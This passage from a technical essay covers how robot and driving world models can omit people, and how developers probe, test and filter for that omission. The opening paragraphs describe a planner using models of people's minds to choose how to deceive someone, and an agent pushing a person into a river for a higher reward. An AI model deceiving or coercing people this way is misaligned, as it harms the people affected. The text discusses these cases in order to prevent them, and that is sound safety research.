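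A planner can use a model of other agents' minds to deceive them. In an illustration in Fei and Zhao's paper, Alice wants to covertly delay Bob while he looks for a folder, and MENTIS selects the option in which she sends him to look elsewhere. MENTIS is predicting what Alice will do, but a planner with Alice's goal could use the same rollouts to choose how to deceive Bob.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, describe a way to remove the incentive to influence people. Write A for the agent's action, Z for some part of a person's state and R for the reward. The agent has an incentive to control Z if its action can affect the reward by way of Z:

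A → Z → R.

Observing Z and responding to it (Z → A) is different from influencing it. An agent can know where someone is and adapt to that without having an incentive to move them. The method keeps Z → A but scores each action as if Z had developed as it would under a default action.

In their example, a person blocks a short path beside a river. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but only if the person is out of the way. The agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent does this and takes the short path. Under the new objective, the agent scores every action as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent notices and takes the short path. It doesn't stop to help, because its reward doesn't include helping.

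The same method would change how the hospital robot responds to a woman walking down the middle of the corridor. Suppose waiting for her takes 4 seconds, contact counts as 100, and she will flatten herself against the wall if the robot keeps going.

| What the planner counts | Cost of going | Cost of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and contact | 0 | 4 | Go |
| Time and contact, with her moving as if the robot had waited | 100 | 4 | Wait |
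| Time, contact and her discomfort, worth 20 | 20 | 4 | Wait |
| Time, contact and her discomfort, worth 1 | 1 | 4 | Go |

In the second row, the planner never benefits when someone makes room, even if that person is happy to take half a step aside. This protects people from being forced aside, but it could make the robot freeze in a crowd again. Counting her discomfort lets the planner distinguish a small courtesy from an imposition, but only if it can predict how she will feel and the designers have chosen a sensible weight. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for states where choosing such a weight is difficult or improper, such as people's political beliefs.

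Removing an incentive also doesn't prevent accidents. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated article recommender, where it slowed the drift in users' tastes without a meaningful loss of accuracy. But tastes drifted even when the recommendations were random, because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw. The method is safe only if actions that aren't aimed at the protected state are unlikely to damage it. A patient's sleep doesn't meet that condition, because a robot with nothing to gain from waking her can still wake her with the noise it makes crossing the threshold.

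Applying the method to everything about a person could remove a safeguard. A penalty for waking the patient would be the same for every route, as it is when a model treats her as uncontrollable, so it would not affect which route the robot takes. To avoid this, a planner could hold her reactions at the default when calculating what the robot gains, and let them vary when calculating the harm to her. It would need to predict both how she would behave if left alone and how each plan would affect her. This requires a better model of her than ordinary planning does.

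## How can the omission be detected and repaired?

A robot can have a clean safety record even if its world model leaves out people, so developers have to test for the omission directly. They can examine the model's latent state, or they can change the scene or the robot's action and see whether the predictions change.

### Probing for people

A developer can check whether the latent state includes people by recording scenes while a separate system, such as motion capture, measures where everyone is. She then freezes the encoder, runs it on the recordings and trains probes on its output to recover each person's position and velocity. A probe for intention has to predict what someone did next, such as whether he stepped off the kerb within two seconds.

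*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) uses a probing method worth copying. It trains both linear and nonlinear probes, reports their errors in physical units such as centimetres, and compares them with a control trained on shuffled answers.

Accuracy can be misleading when the important outcome is rare. If one pedestrian in ten steps out, a probe that always predicts "stays" is right 90% of the time. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* therefore measures

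I(Y; X) / H(Y),

the share of the uncertainty about an outcome Y that the encoded observation X removes. In a test with a pan of hot wax, a probe on colour images was right 87% of the time about whether the wax had overheated, but removed only 22% of the uncertainty. With infrared images, it was right 97% of the time and removed 80%.

The probes in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* predicted which of 64 squares a nearby vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. Before collisions, they gave a clear signal close to the ego vehicle only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash. The squares were 12.5 metres wide, so a test for pedestrians would need a much finer grid.

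A good probe score doesn't guarantee good planning. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026), four versions of a block-pushing model had probe R² scores that differed by less than 0.03, but their success rates ranged from 49% to 93%. A model can also contain information it never uses. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) therefore recommends editing the latent state and comparing the result with random edits and edits towards the wrong target. In *What Probing Reveals*, edits to the predicted position of another vehicle changed the ego vehicle's plan in 113 of 181 cases.

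### Taking a person out of the scene

Another test starts from a recorded scene with a person near the robot's path. The developer makes a copy without the person and runs the model on both versions. If the person should affect the rollouts but they are the same in both cases, the model is leaving the person out. If the rollouts change but a plan that should change doesn't, the fault is probably in the cost function or the search. A third version with an irrelevant change, such as different lighting, shows how much the output changes when it shouldn't.

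*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) applied this test to models that predict a self-driving car's path. Five people watched each recorded scene and marked every road user who affected the car's driving. A road user counted if even one person marked them, yet only 13% did on average. The researchers then deleted all the others, which should not have changed the models' predictions.

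Prediction error here is the distance between the recorded path and the closest of six predicted paths. Deleting the irrelevant road users changed this error by an average of 25% to 38%, depending on the model. The average error itself hardly rose (from 0.376 to 0.395 metres in one model), because predictions improved in some scenes and worsened in others. Developers should therefore average the size of the change in each scene, ignoring its direction.

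Some models seemed to use other vehicles to infer where the road was, even though they had a map. A model that reacts when a road user is deleted may therefore have been using that road user to locate the road. Still, Roelofs and colleagues found that deleting relevant road users had nearly three times the effect of deleting the same number of irrelevant ones.

*Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) criticises the test for labelling road users one at a time but deleting them in groups. If either of two parked vans alone would make the car move over, removing one van doesn't change the car's path, but removing both does.

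Later work found that the fault persists. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) compared five copies of one model, trained from different random starting points. The road users that helped predictions differed between copies about as much as they would by chance. The model's error was 1.116 metres with no information about other road users, 1.053 with information about all of them and 0.961 with information about only the helpful ones, but nobody can identify the helpful ones without already knowing the correct prediction.

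Some repairs for this oversensitivity make models less sensitive to all road users, including those who matter. Roelofs and colleagues randomly deleted stationary road users during training, which needs no labels and reduced the average change from 0.226 to 0.183 metres. Jost and colleagues limited how much information about others could reach the prediction. In one model, this reduced the effect of deleting irrelevant road users from 17.0% to 14.8%, but also reduced the effect of deleting relevant ones from 72.7% to 65.6%. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) reports that two common ways of choosing whom to mask made planners more stable only by also masking road users who mattered.

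The labels also record only who affects the car, so a pedestrian who has to jump out of its way but doesn't slow it down could count as irrelevant. A model could therefore leave her out and still pass this test.

### Erasing a pedestrian from camera images

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the removal test on six driving systems that plan from camera images. They took 246 real scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path and erased the pedestrian with image-editing software. A separate detector still found the pedestrian in 8.5% of the edited images. Because the car was stationary in most of the recordings, they also set the systems' speed input to 4 or 8 metres a second.

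In 787 combinations of scene, speed and system, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian would be. A response counted as avoidance if seeing the pedestrian moved the plan by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance. Only 15 of the 787 responses (1.9%) met both conditions. For every system, making the image look like night moved the plan further on average than removing the pedestrian did.

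This is strong evidence that these plans hardly responded to pedestrians, but it comes from open-loop tests of plans only 2.5 seconds long, and a system might still brake as it got closer. The recorded images also didn't show the motion that the invented speeds implied. Because the test measured only the plans, it doesn't show whether the systems failed to represent the pedestrian or represented her and ignored her.

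The test needs few images for some questions. Fourteen were enough to establish that lighting mattered more than the pedestrian, but determining whether a system responded to danger at all took between 57 and an estimated 1,326.

Some driving models output a reason along with a planned path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) erases the object named in the reason and runs the model again. If the stated reason changes but the path stays the same, the object probably had little influence on the path.

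Developers can also move people instead of removing them, for example by shifting a pedestrian from the pavement into the road in small steps and noting when the plan changes. *CounterScene* (2026) automates a version of this for traffic. It picks the road user whose behaviour keeps a scene safe, sends them towards the point of conflict, and lets the others respond.

### Counting people who vanish

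For a video model, the developer can compare people's tracks in real and generated videos, as Appelle and Lynch did, but use recordings in which everyone stays in view. If 10% of tracks end mid-frame in the real videos and 30% do in the generated ones, the excess is 20 percentage points. Someone should check a sample by hand, since a track can end even when the person hasn't vanished. A second version of the test turns the camera away and back to test the model's memory.

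Training on hidden objects may reduce the problem. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) made 1.5 million synthetic clips in which everyday objects pass behind screens, go into containers, fall or collide, and trained a 16-billion-parameter video model on them. In blind comparisons by 20 people, the model ranked first among the four that continue a video and third among all 14 tested. But this training may not carry over to hidden people, who can stop or turn back behind a screen instead of coming out on the other side as a rolling ball should.

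### Changing the robot's action

A developer can test whether a model's simulated people react to the robot by starting many rollouts from the same moment, half with the robot braking and half with it going ahead, and comparing how often the other person yields. With 100 rollouts per action and a yielding rate near 50%, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 14 percentage points.

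A difference in yielding rates shows that the model uses the action, but not that it predicts the right response, so the developer still has to compare the rates with true ones. One recording isn't enough for that, because the early part doesn't reveal everything that happened later. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* points out that current models predict a general future for the new action. Predicting what would have happened in that episode requires using the rest of the recording to infer what was hidden, such as a car about to leave a side street.

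### When people surprise the model

Accident footage, probabilistic losses and multi-agent training change the world model. Other repairs are meant to limit the harm from the mistakes it will make.

In 2018, Jaime Fisac and colleagues proposed a human model that becomes less confident when someone behaves unexpectedly. It assumes that a person in state x chooses action u with probability

P(u | x, β) ∝ exp(β Q(x, u)),

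where Q measures how well the action serves the person's presumed goal. A high β means that she reliably takes the best action, and β = 0 means that the model can't tell her actions apart. The robot starts with a belief b(β) and updates it after each action:

b′(β) ∝ P(u | x, β) b(β).

Suppose the hospital robot's model of the woman gives walking straight on a score of 1 and turning a score of 0. The robot assigns a 90% probability to β = 3 and 10% to β = 0, so it predicts with 91% confidence that she will go straight. If she turns, its confidence that she will go straight next time falls to 71%, and if she turns again, it falls to 53%. The robot then predicts a wider range of places where she might be, and keeps further away.

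This corrects a model that would otherwise keep making the same wrong prediction with high confidence, but it can't help with the first wrong prediction or with someone the robot hasn't detected. It can also make the robot freeze in a narrow corridor.

Conformal prediction instead sets the size of the safety region from past errors. The developer runs a predictor on recorded walks it wasn't trained on and measures how far each person ended up from the prediction. With n walks and an acceptable failure rate δ, the radius is the k-th smallest error, where

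k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉.

With 99 walks and δ = 5%, this is the 95th smallest. If new people resemble the recorded ones, at least 95% of them will end up inside their circles, however bad the predictor is, because a worse predictor produces bigger circles.

The guarantee holds only on average over everyone, so if 2% of the people in a hospital are running children, the circles could miss all of them and still meet the 95% target. The guarantee can also fail if people respond differently to the robot than they did in the recordings, which is likely once the planner starts using the circles.

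*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* shows that this method can make a robot too cautious when its model lacks information. In one experiment, a robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice, and conformal calibration set how much predicted risk of a spill it would accept. When the bottle was full, the robot spilled in 14% of trials whether or not the model had a touch sensor. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the model with touch allowed 60% of pours, while the one with only a camera allowed 18%. Calibration can't supply the missing information, so the robot has to refuse more often. Similarly, a robot that can't tell who is about to step out would have to slow down for everyone.

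### Why a latent filter shares the planner's blind spots

A safety filter checks each action the planner proposes and replaces dangerous ones with a fallback, such as braking. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) builds one in latent space. A classifier learns to recognise failures from the latent state, and the world model's rollouts identify the states from which the robot can still avoid them. This lets designers cover failures that are hard to describe with equations.

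However, *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) notes that the filter's training and its checks both rely on futures that the latent model predicts. The filter also receives only the latent state and the action, so it has the same limit as the cost function in the sleeping-patient example. If the latent state is the same whether or not the woman is in the corridor, the filter has to allow full speed in both cases or forbid it in both, however well its classifier is trained.

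In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested this in a simulated maze where a planner steered a ball past a block visible only in the camera images. They compared a safety filter on the planner's own latent state, one on a latent state trained partly on safety labels, and one with a separate encoder trained only on those labels. They also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other.

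| What the filter uses | Pairs told apart | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's latent state | 0% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| Latent state trained partly on safety labels | 10% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 86% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but it hit the block in 11% of episodes and a wall in 37%. With the separate encoder, the collision rates fell to 1% and 6%.

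Mootz and colleagues used conformal calibration to set each filter to accept about 2% of all dangerous actions, and the actual rates were close to that. But the filter on the planner's latent state accepted 15.3% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. Most of the dangers must have been walls, which the filter could avoid using the ball's position. Similarly, a developer who reports one failure rate for all hazards could miss a much higher rate for hazards involving people.

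The separate encoder can recover what the planner's encoder dropped, but not what the camera never recorded. It also needs labelled examples of danger. The ball could hit things thousands of times in simulation, but developers can't collect data that way with pedestrians, so they would need simulated people or near misses. The 2% rate is for random actions like those in the data, and a planner that searches for actions the filter wrongly accepts could do worse.

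Training with extra sensors can also make a model learn what matters. In the hot-wax task, a filter based on colour images alone lifted the pan off the heat in only 15% of trials. When the world model also had to predict infrared images during training, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, still using only the colour camera. It often acted earlier than necessary, because it had learned what to do but couldn't estimate the temperature accurately. Developers could also train a robot's model to predict people's measured positions, but they would need recordings made with equipment that measures those positions.

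### Checks that don't use the world model

Some safety checks work from measured distances and speeds, so they can protect a person the world model leaves out. In the maze, a filter that received the block's exact position never let the ball hit it, and the planner reached 74% of its goals. Real robots, however, have to get such positions from sensors.

For cars, the best-known set of rules is responsibility-sensitive safety, which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye proposed in 2017. It requires a car travelling at speed v behind another at speed w to keep a gap of at least

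d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B.

The rear car may accelerate at up to a during its reaction time ρ and then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than B. If both travel at 20 metres a second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds and a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the required gap is about 43 metres. Other rules cover cutting in, right of way and places where the view is blocked.

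These rules require limits on what the other driver might do, but not a forecast of what he will do. Such limits are hard to choose for pedestrians, because a car that assumes anyone on the pavement could step out at any moment would crawl along a busy street, while assuming they will all stay there gives them no protection.

The ISO 10218 standards for industrial robots include a similar method, called speed and separation monitoring. The robot slows or stops before a person gets closer than roughly

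S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C.

Here v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, T_r is the system's reaction time, T_s is the time the robot takes to stop, B is how far it moves while stopping, and C allows for measurement errors and for a hand that gets past the sensor before the sensor reacts. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards an arm moving at 1 metre a second, with T_r = 0.1 seconds, T_s = 0.3 seconds, B = 0.15 metres and C = 0.2 metres. The robot has to keep about 1.1 metres away.

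The calculation assumes that the person is walking straight at the robot, so the robot doesn't need to predict her intentions. However, it stops often. An arm that followed this rule couldn't share an object with someone, as many of the HARP-Bench tasks require. A delivery robot that kept the same distance in a corridor 2 metres wide would stop for everyone it met.

These checks also cover only physical safety. The hospital robot could keep the required distance from everyone and still wake the patient on the ward.
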